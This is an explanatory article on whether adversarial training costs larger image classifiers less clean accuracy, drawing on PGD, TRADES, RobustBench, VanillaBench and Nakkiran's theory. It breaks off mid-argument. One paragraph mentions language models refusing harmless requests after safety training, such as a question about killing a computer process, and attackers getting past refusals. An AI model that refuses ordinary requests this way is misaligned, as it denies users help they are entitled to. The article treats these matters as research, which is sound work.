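# Does the robustness–accuracy trade-off shrink as models grow?

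## What is the robustness–accuracy trade-off?

A machine-learning model trained to withstand deliberately altered inputs tends to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs than a model trained in the usual way. This loss of accuracy is called the robustness–accuracy trade-off. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Language models trained to refuse harmful requests show a similar loss.

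### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, to make a model err. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, then labelled the panda a gibbon, according to the survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). A person can't see the change because no pixel value moved by more than about one step on the scale that image files use.

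The pattern is computed from the network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change would make the output worse. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by the same tiny amount ε in its harmful direction. Each change has little effect alone, but the effects add up. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, the total shift is ε·m·n, so it grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out.

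Robustness is defined relative to a threat model, the set of alterations an attacker may make. For images, this is usually an l-infinity limit, which is a maximum change ε to each colour value. Files store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets ε at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also assumes that the attacker knows the network completely. Researchers chose these limits so that the correct label should stay the same after any permitted change. That mostly holds, but *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimates from a small human test that about one in ten attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fits its label, so even people could not get a perfect score.

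Most of the evidence comes from three datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has fewer examples. ImageNet, in its usual version, has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, at much higher resolution.

### How adversarial training works

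Ordinary training adjusts a network until its average loss on the training images is small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective its standard form. For a training set of n images it is:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

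Here θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Image i is xᵢ, its correct label is yᵢ, and the sum divided by n is the average over all the images. The alteration to image i is δᵢ, the threat model S is the set of allowed alterations, and L is the loss. The inner step finds the allowed alteration that makes the loss on each image as high as possible, and the outer step chooses parameters that keep the average of those worst-case losses low.

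Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, or PGD, which repeats one small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,\, x^{t},\, y)\right)\right)$$

The superscript t counts the steps. The gradient ∇L shows which way to push each colour value, sgn keeps only the direction (up or down), and α is the size of the push. Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to the edge of that range.

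For CIFAR-10 they used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2, on the scale from 0 to 255. A colour value of 120, for example, may move between 112 and 128. PGD starts at a random point in that range, say 127. If the gradient shows that a higher value raises the loss, the step leads to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. If the gradient points down, the step leads to 125. Each step changes all 3,072 colour values of the image at once, so the next step needs a new gradient. After the seventh step, the network trains on the resulting image with the original label. This changes the parameters, so the next visit to the same image needs a new attack. Bartoldson and colleagues put a training iteration with a ten-step attack at nine times the compute of an ordinary one.

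The objective doesn't require clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered test inputs, to fall, and in an early experiment it rose. Goodfellow and colleagues used their one-step attack to train a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the error on ordinary digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, later found that such gains occur when the training set is small, because the altered copies serve as useful extra data. With the full dataset, the robust networks had lower clean accuracy than networks trained normally, and training against stronger attacks lowered it further. They also proved that a trade-off is unavoidable for some tasks.

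### A dial between the two accuracies

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, made the trade-off adjustable. They split the errors a network makes under attack into two groups. Some are images that it gets wrong anyway. The others are images that it gets right, but that lie so close to the border between two classes that a permitted alteration can carry them across. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each group:

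$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,L(f(x),\,y) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)} L(f(x),\,f(x'))\right]$$

E stands for the average over the training images, f(x) is the network's output on an image x, and B(x,ε) is the set of altered copies x′ within the limit ε. L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The term with the maximum penalizes instability by comparing the network's output on the image with its output on the worst altered copy, without using the correct label. The weight 1/λ, which later papers often write as β, sets how much this penalty counts.

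Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with different weights and attacked each version with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Architecture, data and ε stay fixed down the table, so the differences in accuracy come from the weight alone. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, the network gains about four points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy it loses, but between 1 and 5 it gains little more than one. A published pair of accuracies is one point on such a curve, and a network can seem to lose little clean accuracy to its defence because its makers chose a low weight. The trade-off also depends on the task. On MNIST, with a different ε, the same range of weights lowered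 clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because digits are easier to classify.

### Measuring robustness

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly no matter which permitted change an attacker makes. It cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can also leave the image unchanged.

Testers measure clean accuracy by counting the unaltered images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is much harder to measure because checking every permitted alteration is computationally infeasible, so testers run attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. An attack may fail even when another would succeed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and weak attacks inflate it.

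Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that earlier evaluations of robustness had been badly flawed. Most papers had relied on PGD or something weaker, and PGD can fail even against a network that isn't robust. This can happen because the step size is badly chosen or because the network is overconfident. When a network is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. In one such network, dividing the output scores by a constant, which changes none of the decisions, restored the gradient and lowered the measured robustness.

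Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with no settings to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the usual loss;
- the same algorithm with a loss that rescaling the scores does not affect;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the answer;
- Square Attack, which needs no gradients and works by querying the network.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. Croce and Hein used this sequence of attacks to test more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

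Croce and colleagues use AutoAttack as the standard test for RobustBench, their public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. They exclude certain designs, such as networks with random components, that tend to obstruct attacks without making the classifier more robust. The larger network that Zhang and colleagues trained with TRADES had a robust accuracy of 56.6% under the older 20-step attack they used, but RobustBench lists it at 53.1%. For comparison, the leaderboard also includes an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

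Both of these are WideResNets, the usual architecture for CIFAR-10 in this field. In the name WideResNet-d-w, d is the number of layers and w is a multiplier for the width of each layer. Depth and width largely determine the network's capacity, meaning how complex a function it can represent. Capacity can't be measured directly, so researchers use the parameter count as a proxy. The networks that Bartoldson and colleagues trained range from 6 million parameters for WideResNet-28-4 to 316 million for WideResNet-82-16.

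### Why the cost matters

An attack affects the inputs that an attacker touches, while a loss of clean accuracy affects everybody else. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, expect the trade-off to degrade ordinary use and to limit the adoption of adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, draws the line with two cases: an organisation might accept a loss of 2 points as an insurance premium, while a loss of 10 might make the model unusable in production. (The average gaps in that benchmark fall on both sides of 10, depending on the dataset.)

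These are researchers' judgements, and neither paper surveys the organisations that would have to decide. Still, a rough calculation supports them. Zhang and colleagues report 95.3% clean accuracy for an ordinary WideResNet-34-10 and 84.9% for the TRADES version, which has 53.1% robust accuracy on RobustBench. If the ordinary network gets every attacked image wrong and all errors are equally bad, the robust network gives more correct answers overall only when attackers alter more than about 16% of its inputs. Few services can expect that many attacks. If robust training lowered clean accuracy by only 2 points, the threshold would be under 4%. The calculation changes where one successful attack could be a disaster, but for an operator who faces few attackers and whose errors do little harm, the choice depends mostly on how much clean accuracy is lost.

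Language models face a similar trade-off. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get past the refusal by disguising a request or adding text found by an optimisation program. Adversarial safety training trains the model on such attacks to reduce the attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the harmful answer. This can lower the model's scores on ordinary tasks like mathematics or programming. It can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless requests. For example, it may refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because of the word "kill". Text has no agreed equivalent of ε, so results are harder to compare than for images.

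### Three claims about size

Research on scale supports several statements about larger models that are easy to mistake for one another:

- Larger models are more robust.
- Larger models have higher clean accuracy after adversarial training.
- The cost of adversarial training falls with size, so that the clean accuracy of a robust model comes closer to that of an ordinary model of the same size.

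The trade-off shrinks as models grow only if larger models lose less accuracy on unaltered images when they are made robust. The other two statements are well supported but do not establish this. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to WideResNets of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will keep rising slowly with more parameters and data, up to a ceiling near 90%. Their forecast does not include how accurate an ordinary network of each size would be on unaltered images, which is needed to measure the loss.

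The ImageNet table that Croce and colleagues publish shows how the confusion arises. It includes four adversarially trained networks of one family, ConvNeXt, all from the same research project:

| Network, smallest to largest | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.7% | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 74.1% | 52.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 77.0% | 57.7% |

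Both accuracies rise at every step, but we can't tell from the table whether the trade-off shrinks, because ordinary networks also tend to improve with size and the table includes no ordinarily trained ConvNeXt. From the smallest network to the largest, clean accuracy rises by 4.3 points. The gap in clean accuracy between the ordinary and robust versions shrank by 2.3 points if the ordinary ones gained 2 over the same range, but grew by 1.7 if they gained 6.

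## How can one tell whether the cost shrinks with size?

The ConvNeXt table lacks one column, the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained ConvNeXt of each size. Researchers call a network trained without adversarial examples a vanilla model. The matched gap is the clean accuracy of a vanilla model minus that of an adversarially trained model with the same architecture, size and training data:

$$G(N) = A_{\text{vanilla}}(N) - A_{\text{robust}}(N)$$

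N is the number of parameters, and each A is a clean accuracy. If G falls as N grows and nothing else changes, the robustness–accuracy trade-off shrinks with size.

### The ideal experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to measure this on CIFAR-10. It picks one family of networks in five sizes and trains each size twice on the same images, once normally and once with adversarial examples at ε = 8/255. It tunes the training settings separately for each of the ten combinations, then repeats every run with several random seeds. The seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order of the images, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with slightly different accuracies.

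Repeated training runs are important because the change in the gap from one model size to another depends on four accuracies, each with its own noise. If the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3 points for each accuracy, it is 0.6 points for the change in the gap. One run of each kind would therefore not be enough to distinguish a half-point shrinkage from chance.

Training can give different relative weights to clean and robust accuracy, so each network size has a whole curve of possible results. For the full experiment, researchers have to train networks of each size with several of these weightings and measure how much clean accuracy each size loses to reach a particular robust accuracy, say 50%. This takes a lot of compute, which probably explains why so few have done it.

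In one case study, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) examines spam classifiers built from Pythia, a family of language models in many sizes. The study allows accuracy on unaltered messages to fall by at most 2 points from each model's own accuracy before adversarial training. It then measures how much computation each size needs until an attack called GCG, which searches for text that makes the classifier err, succeeds no more than 10% of the time. The success rate must still be that low at the next check, so that a single chance result doesn't count.

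This design can show whether larger models need less adversarial training for the same small loss. It can't show how the loss itself changes with size, because any loss under 2 points passes. To keep total computation similar, the smallest model gets 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest gets 5. Every such experiment must choose whether to hold computation or the number of rounds equal across sizes, because it can't do both.

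### Points or ratios

Even perfect data can leave the answer open. Take two invented networks:

| Network | Clean accuracy, vanilla | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 80% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Large | 96% | 90% | 6 | 2.5 |

The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is smaller in the large network when measured in percentage points, at 6 compared with 10 in the small one. But the large network's errors grow by a larger factor. They rise from 4 per hundred images to 10, a factor of 2.5, while the small network's errors double from 10 to 20. The odds, meaning the number of correct answers per error, also fall by a larger factor in the large network, about 2.7 (from 24 to 9) compared with 2.25 (from 9 to 4) in the small one.

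Epidemiologists meet this problem when they ask whether a treatment works better in one group of patients than in another. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, explain that the answer depends on whether the effect is measured as a difference or a ratio. If the treatment and the group both influence the outcome, the effect must differ between groups on at least one of these measures. Adversarial training and network size both influence the number of errors, so the gap in points and the error ratio can't both stay constant as networks grow. A claim that the cost "depends on size" therefore means little without a stated measure.

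The right measure depends on what one wants to know. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders such as autism, recommends differences for public-health purposes and ratios for some questions about mechanism. The same division makes sense for image classifiers. An operator who has to deal with the mistakes should use the difference in percentage points, because it gives the number of additional errors, which is 100 per thousand images for the small network and 60 for the large one. Someone who wants to know whether adversarial training affects a large network less than a small one should look at the ratio too.

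Some evidence also suggests that a percentage point of accuracy represents a larger difference near the top of the scale than in the middle. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) compares classifiers' accuracies on familiar test images with their accuracies on images from new sources. The relation is closer to a straight line when the scale is stretched near 0% and 100%, especially if the accuracies span a wide range. However, the improvement can be modest (the fit rises from 0.98 to 1.0 for one pair of datasets), and the paper doesn't study the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

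If the robust and vanilla networks had the same clean accuracy at some size, the accuracy gap at that size would be zero on every scale, so the choice of scale would not matter there.

### Ways to get the wrong answer

Vanilla networks have little room left to improve on CIFAR-10. Their best accuracy was already 99.37% in 2019, according to Bunzel, and it has been 99.50% since 2020. Anything that helps robust networks therefore narrows the gap. That narrowing is real in percentage points, but it may be more because the test is easy than because robust training lowers accuracy less. On a harder dataset, the larger vanilla network might still pull ahead.

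Another error is to compare networks at different places on their trade-off curves. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports results for two versions of a small network trained on CIFAR-10 with a method called ReBAT. In one version the attack used in training stayed at the usual strength, and in the other it grew stronger partway through, up to a limit such as 10/255. The stronger attack lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack went from 50.7% to 50.9%. So the matched gap of this network can differ by 4.5 points with almost no difference in robustness. If a researcher trained a small network with the stronger attack and a large one with the usual attack, the gap would seem to shrink with size.

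Fairness research overlooked this kind of problem for years. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, studied methods that make a classifier's error rates similar across demographic groups, usually making it less accurate. Hundreds of papers had reported improvements over a simple method that sets a different acceptance threshold for each group on a finished classifier. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on tables of survey data and found that the simple method, applied to the most accurate model, matched or beat every other method they could test. They trace the earlier claims to two errors. Researchers had started from unconstrained models of different quality, and they had compared methods that equalised error rates to different degrees.

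Both errors have exact counterparts here, which are using vanilla baselines of different quality and comparing robust networks with different robust accuracies. Cruz and Hardt could recover an unconstrained version of any fair classifier by resetting its thresholds, but adversarial training changes the network's parameters, so researchers have to train a matching vanilla network separately.

A single score for the trade-off can't show whether the gap changes with size either. Wang and colleagues rank methods by the average of clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, and take many of the figures for other methods from the original papers. This may be reasonable for ranking methods on one network, but the average doesn't measure the gap because it leaves out the vanilla network.

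Size also tends to grow together with data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits a line to finished models, from the compact ResNet50 to the huge DINOv2-G, in which each tenfold increase in parameters goes with a fall of 13.4 points in attack success rate. Its authors think that sheer capacity may matter more than the training method. However, the models differ in training data and learning objective as well as size, and a line through such a collection can't separate these influences. (The attacks also include random noise, masks and ordinary image corruptions, so the success rate isn't a worst case within a fixed ε.)

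Training data alone can have a large effect on clean accuracy. The leaderboard of Croce and colleagues lists two robust networks from the same 2020 project with the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16. The one trained with additional images has 91.1% clean accuracy, and the other has 85.3%. A fair comparison for the 91.1% network would be a normally trained network with the same architecture and the same additional images. Such counterparts are often missing, including for robust versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the web.

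Training settings can also distort the comparison. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* that papers on adversarial training used very inconsistent basic settings. A slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps the parameters small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, which is more than the improvements many papers reported. Wider networks can need different settings from narrow ones. If a team finds good settings on a small network and reuses them on a large one, the large robust network may do worse than it could, and the gap will look too wide for large networks. The gap will look too narrow if the team tunes its robust networks carefully but uses off-the-shelf vanilla ones.

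Leaderboards add a selection problem, because researchers publish their successes. If a team trains twenty versions of a small network but only one of a large network, and publishes the best of each, luck is more likely to inflate the small network's score. The networks are also designed for different purposes, and Croce and colleagues point out that some of those they list were meant to be compact or quick to train. When they repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on four networks, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.02 points. The measurement is therefore stable, but this test doesn't show how much the result would change if someone trained the network again.

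### VanillaBench

The largest collection of gaps is VanillaBench, which Bunzel compiled in July 2026. It compares the clean accuracy of each of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with several vanilla references. Four of these come from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results: the best vanilla model, the median one, the median of the top ten, and the best one up to the year in which the robust network appeared. Another, the architecture-matched reference, is a published accuracy for the same kind of network, or for a related one when no exact figure exists.

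Three groups of networks face l-infinity attacks. A fourth faces l2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of the change to each colour value. These are the mean gaps in points:

| Dataset and threat model | Robust networks | Best vanilla model | Median vanilla model | Architecture-matched | Direct matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
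| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30) |

The measured gap depends heavily on the reference model. On ImageNet the mean gap is 17.9 points against the best vanilla model and 8.5 against an architecture-matched one, so more than half of the larger figure comes from comparing different architectures. The architecture-matched figure is the closest one here to the matched gap, but it is only approximate because Bunzel didn't train the vanilla networks on the same data as the robust ones.

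The gap also varies widely around these averages. On CIFAR-10 with l-infinity attacks, the gap to the matched reference ranges from 0.1 to 15.8 points, and on CIFAR-100 from 6.9 to 34.5. Even the ten most robust networks in each group trail the median vanilla model by an average of 4.6 to 15.1 points, depending on the group.

Bunzel counts two cases in which a robust network had higher clean accuracy than its matched reference, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with l2 attacks and by 0.39 on ImageNet. The paper also mentions an l2 network that was 0.17 points ahead, so these two are probably just the largest margins in their groups. Neither case is strong evidence that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy. The CIFAR-10 margin appears to belong to a WideResNet-70-16 with 95.74% clean accuracy, which had additional training data and was compared with a smaller network, WideResNet-40-8.

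The robust model's 0.39-point lead on ImageNet appears to come from a mismatched comparison. It fits a comparison between a robust vision transformer called ViT-B, with 76.3% clean accuracy, and the vanilla ViT-B/32, which the PyTorch library's catalogue, *Models and pre-trained weights*, lists at 75.9%. The same catalogue lists ViT-B/16, which has about as many parameters but cuts the image into smaller patches, at 81.1%. The robust network would be 4.8 points behind that one. The 0.39-point lead is also well within the noise, because Croce and colleagues test ImageNet networks on only 5,000 images, which gives an accuracy near 76% a standard error of about 0.6 points.

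### Gaps by year

Bunzel also gives the mean clean accuracy of the robust networks published each year and the best vanilla accuracy up to that year. Subtracting one from the other gives a history of the gap:

| Year | CIFAR-10 l-infinity, mean of robust networks | Gap to best vanilla | ImageNet, mean of robust networks | Gap to best vanilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 6.4 | – | – |
| 2019 | 87.0% | 12.4 | 62.6% | 25.0 |
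| 2020 | 84.6% | 14.9 | 60.3% | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 88.4% | 11.1 | – | – |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 72.6% | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 93.2% | 6.3 | 75.9% | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 8.1 | 77.4% | 13.7 |

The gap on ImageNet has more than halved since 2020. The gap on CIFAR-10 has also narrowed since then, but less steadily, and its 2018 figure is low only because the best vanilla model that year was much weaker, at 93.6%. Data, training methods and architectures also changed over these years, and the yearly averages in the table don't separate their effects from that of size, so they don't show that larger networks lose less accuracy when made robust.

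### What VanillaBench leaves open

VanillaBench doesn't directly show whether the gap shrinks with size, because Bunzel doesn't break it down by parameter count. Its proxies also make this hard to work out from the data. Of the 184 matched networks, 94 have a related network as their reference because nobody has published a vanilla accuracy for the exact architecture. This particularly affects some of the largest networks. WideResNet-70-16 is compared with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, at 95.34%, which is a lower reference than the 96.0% used for the smaller WideResNet-28-10 from its own architecture.

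Two robust networks from a single 2023 project show the effect of this. On the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, the WideResNet-28-10 has 92.4% clean accuracy and the WideResNet-70-16 has 93.3%. With Bunzel's references, the gap falls from 3.6 points for the smaller network to 2.1 for the larger, but nearly half of that fall comes from the switch of reference. The leaderboard's own vanilla WideResNet-28-10 scores only 94.8%. With that baseline for the smaller network, the gap barely changes, from 2.3 points to 2.1.

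The ImageNet references have other weaknesses. Bunzel counts all 30 as direct matches, although RobustBench lists several of the robust networks with modified architectures. Bunzel also deliberately uses the original training recipes for the vanilla networks, and recipes have improved since. PyTorch's *how to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* describes a newer one that raised the accuracy of a vanilla ResNet-50 by more than 4.7 points, to 80.9%, without changing the architecture. A robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench with 64.0% clean accuracy is 12.1 points behind the vanilla network trained with the old recipe and 16.8 behind the one trained with the new recipe.

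The collection is also ageing. RobustBench lists no network newer than September 2024, so VanillaBench can't register any later progress.

### A rough gap by size

The missing column of the ConvNeXt table can at least be approximated. PyTorch publishes vanilla accuracies for all four sizes, and Croce and colleagues list the adversarially trained ones:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy, vanilla | Clean accuracy, adversarially trained | Gap in points | Errors multiplied by |
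|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | 82.5% | 72.7% | 9.8 | 1.56 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 million | 83.6% | 74.1% | 9.5 | 1.58 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 84.1% | 75.9% | 8.2 | 1.51 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 84.4% | 77.0% | 7.4 | 1.48 |

The gap is 2.4 points smaller with about seven times as many parameters. The error ratio also falls, though only slightly and not at every step, so the two measures move in the same direction here, unlike in the invented example. The larger networks' robust accuracy rises from 49.5% to 57.7%, so weaker defences don't explain the smaller gap.

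This still falls well short of the ideal experiment. The robust networks have a modified first stage, different teams trained the two sets, and there is one network of each kind. The vanilla ConvNeXts gain only 1.9 points from the smallest to the largest, and a training recipe better suited to large networks could increase that gain and remove some of the shrinkage.

ResNet-50 and its wider version, WideResNet-50-2, give an idea of how much the baseline's training recipe matters. PyTorch lists both networks with the old recipe and the new one, and RobustBench has robust versions of both from one 2020 project, with 64.0% and 68.5% clean accuracy. From the narrower network to the wider one, the gap in clean accuracy between the baseline and the robust version falls from 12.1 to 10.0 points with the old baselines and from 16.8 to 13.1 points with the new ones. The fall is nearly twice as large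 with the new baselines. Using the old baseline for ResNet-50 and the new one for the wider network would make the gap rise from 12.1 to 13.1 points.

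## Could the trade-off come from networks being too small?

In the ConvNeXt and ResNet comparisons, the larger networks lost less clean accuracy when made robust. One possible reason is that a robust classifier has to be more complex than one that is only accurate. A small network would then lack the capacity to be both, so training it to be robust would lower its accuracy. If this capacity hypothesis is right, the matched gap should shrink as networks grow, and vanish once they are large enough. That size could be anywhere from a few more units to more parameters than any computer could store.

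Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considered three explanations for the trade-off. Learning a robust classifier might take a larger network, more training examples, or more computation. All three explanations assume that a robust classifier exists, and Nakkiran took human vision as evidence that one does for images. Tsipras and colleagues had instead traced the trade-off to the data itself. Mądry and colleagues had already found that some small networks failed to learn under adversarial training, but Nakkiran was the first to prove, using two artificial tasks, that a lack of capacity could cause the trade-off.

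### A vote that an attacker can overturn

In the first task, Construction 1, an input is a list of n numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label y is also +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each number matches the label with probability 51%, independently of the others, and the attacker may change every number by up to ε = 1/2.

One number is almost useless for guessing the label, but the sum of many is informative. With 10,000 numbers, about 5,100 agree with the label and 4,900 disagree, so the sum averages 200 in the label's direction, with a standard deviation of 100. Its sign gives the right label about 97.7% of the time. The attacker can shift the sum by 5,000, far more than the average lead of 200. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 29.

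Unequal weights don't solve the problem. Suppose a linear rule gives the i-th number a weight wᵢ and predicts the sign of the weighted sum. The attacker moves each number by ε in whichever direction hurts, so the rule is still right only if

$$\sum_i w_i\,y\,x_i \;>\; \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Each product y·xᵢ averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. (Nakkiran has 0.01 here, a slip that does not affect the argument.) The left side therefore averages at most 0.02·Σ|wᵢ|. If ε is larger than 0.02, the rule survives the attack only when the left side happens to be well above its average. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent terms strays far from its average, bounds the probability of this:

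$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \exp\left(-\frac{(\epsilon-0.02)^2\,\left(\sum_i|w_i|\right)^2}{2\sum_i w_i^2}\right)$$

The bound is at its weakest, about 89% for ε = 1/2, when all the weight is on a single number. It falls quickly as the weight spreads over more numbers, but a linear rule has to spread its weight to be accurate on unaltered inputs. The conflict is easy to calculate for rules that count some of the numbers equally and ignore the rest:

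| Numbers counted | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 101 | 58.0% | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | practically 0% |

Nakkiran proved a general trade-off for these rules, whose weights are all 0 or 1:

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{clean error})^{\gamma} \;\ge\; 1, \qquad \gamma = \frac{(\epsilon-0.02)^2}{2\ln(1/0.49)}$$

(The formula for γ uses the corrected average.) A rule that counts k numbers is always wrong when all k disagree with the label, so its clean error is at least 0.49 to the power k. Its robust accuracy also shrinks exponentially with k, and eliminating k from the two bounds gives the theorem. For ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16, so a rule with a clean error of 1% has a robust accuracy of at most 48%. As the clean error approaches zero, so does the robust accuracy.

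Rounding every number to +1 or −1 before the vote avoids the trade-off. The attacker can lower a +1 only to 0.5, which rounds back to +1, so the vote keeps its 97.7% accuracy under attack. A neural network can do this rounding with one extra layer that has one or two units per input number. Among linear rules, switching from the full vote to the robust one-number rule lowers clean accuracy by about 47 points. With the extra layer, no clean accuracy is lost, so on this task the matched gap disappears after a modest increase in size.

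### A robust rule that is too large to use

Nakkiran points out that rounding works so well only because the inputs have just two possible values. The second task, Construction 2, has no such shortcut. Its input is a number followed by a string z of n random bits. The label is g(z), where g is a function so irregular that no program can predict it noticeably better than chance without running for a time exponential in n. The number in front is ε when the label is 1 and 0 when the label is 0, so it reveals the label.

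A rule that relies on this number has 100% clean accuracy. The attacker can swap ε and 0, which reduces the rule's robust accuracy to zero. The bits survive the attack, so a robust classifier can recover them and compute g(z), but this takes exponential time. If g is a random function, the classifier essentially needs a table with an entry for every possible string, which for 100 bits is about 10³⁰ entries.

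A network of practical size can use the giveaway, or it can ignore its input and always give the same answer, which is right about half the time with or without an attack. Making it robust therefore lowers its clean accuracy by about 50 points. The same would be true of a network ten or a thousand times larger, and the gap would close only at a size nobody could build. So the capacity hypothesis holds in both of Nakkiran's tasks, but using a larger network is a practical remedy only in the first.

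Nakkiran doesn't expect functions this hard to occur in nature, and suggests that a more realistic g would be hard only for networks up to some size. In that case, the gap would stay wide up to that size and could close beyond it.

Training may also fail to find a robust classifier that the network could represent, in which case more capacity alone may not help. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) constructed tasks with this property under standard cryptographic assumptions. They also proved that, conversely, any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield a one-way function, a basic ingredient of cryptography that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They would be very surprised if ordinary image classification produced one, so they suspect that efficient robust classifiers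 for natural tasks can be learned if they exist. This would not help with a task like Construction 2, which has no efficient robust classifier.

### Training images and new images

In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) made a more realistic assumption, that examples of different classes are more than twice as far apart as an attack can move an input. Earlier measurements suggest this is true of real image datasets. Under this assumption, a robust classifier always exists, because an attack can't change which class has the member nearest to the input. They then asked how large a network must be to represent such a classifier.

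A network of moderate size is enough to fit the training set robustly. If attacks reach less than a quarter of the distance between the classes, a network with on the order of N·d parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms, can classify N training points correctly under every permitted attack. Here d is the number of values in each input. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so N·d is about 154 million. The true requirement might be far lower, because Li and colleagues proved only that on the order of √(N·d) parameters are necessary, which is about 12,000 for CIFAR-10.

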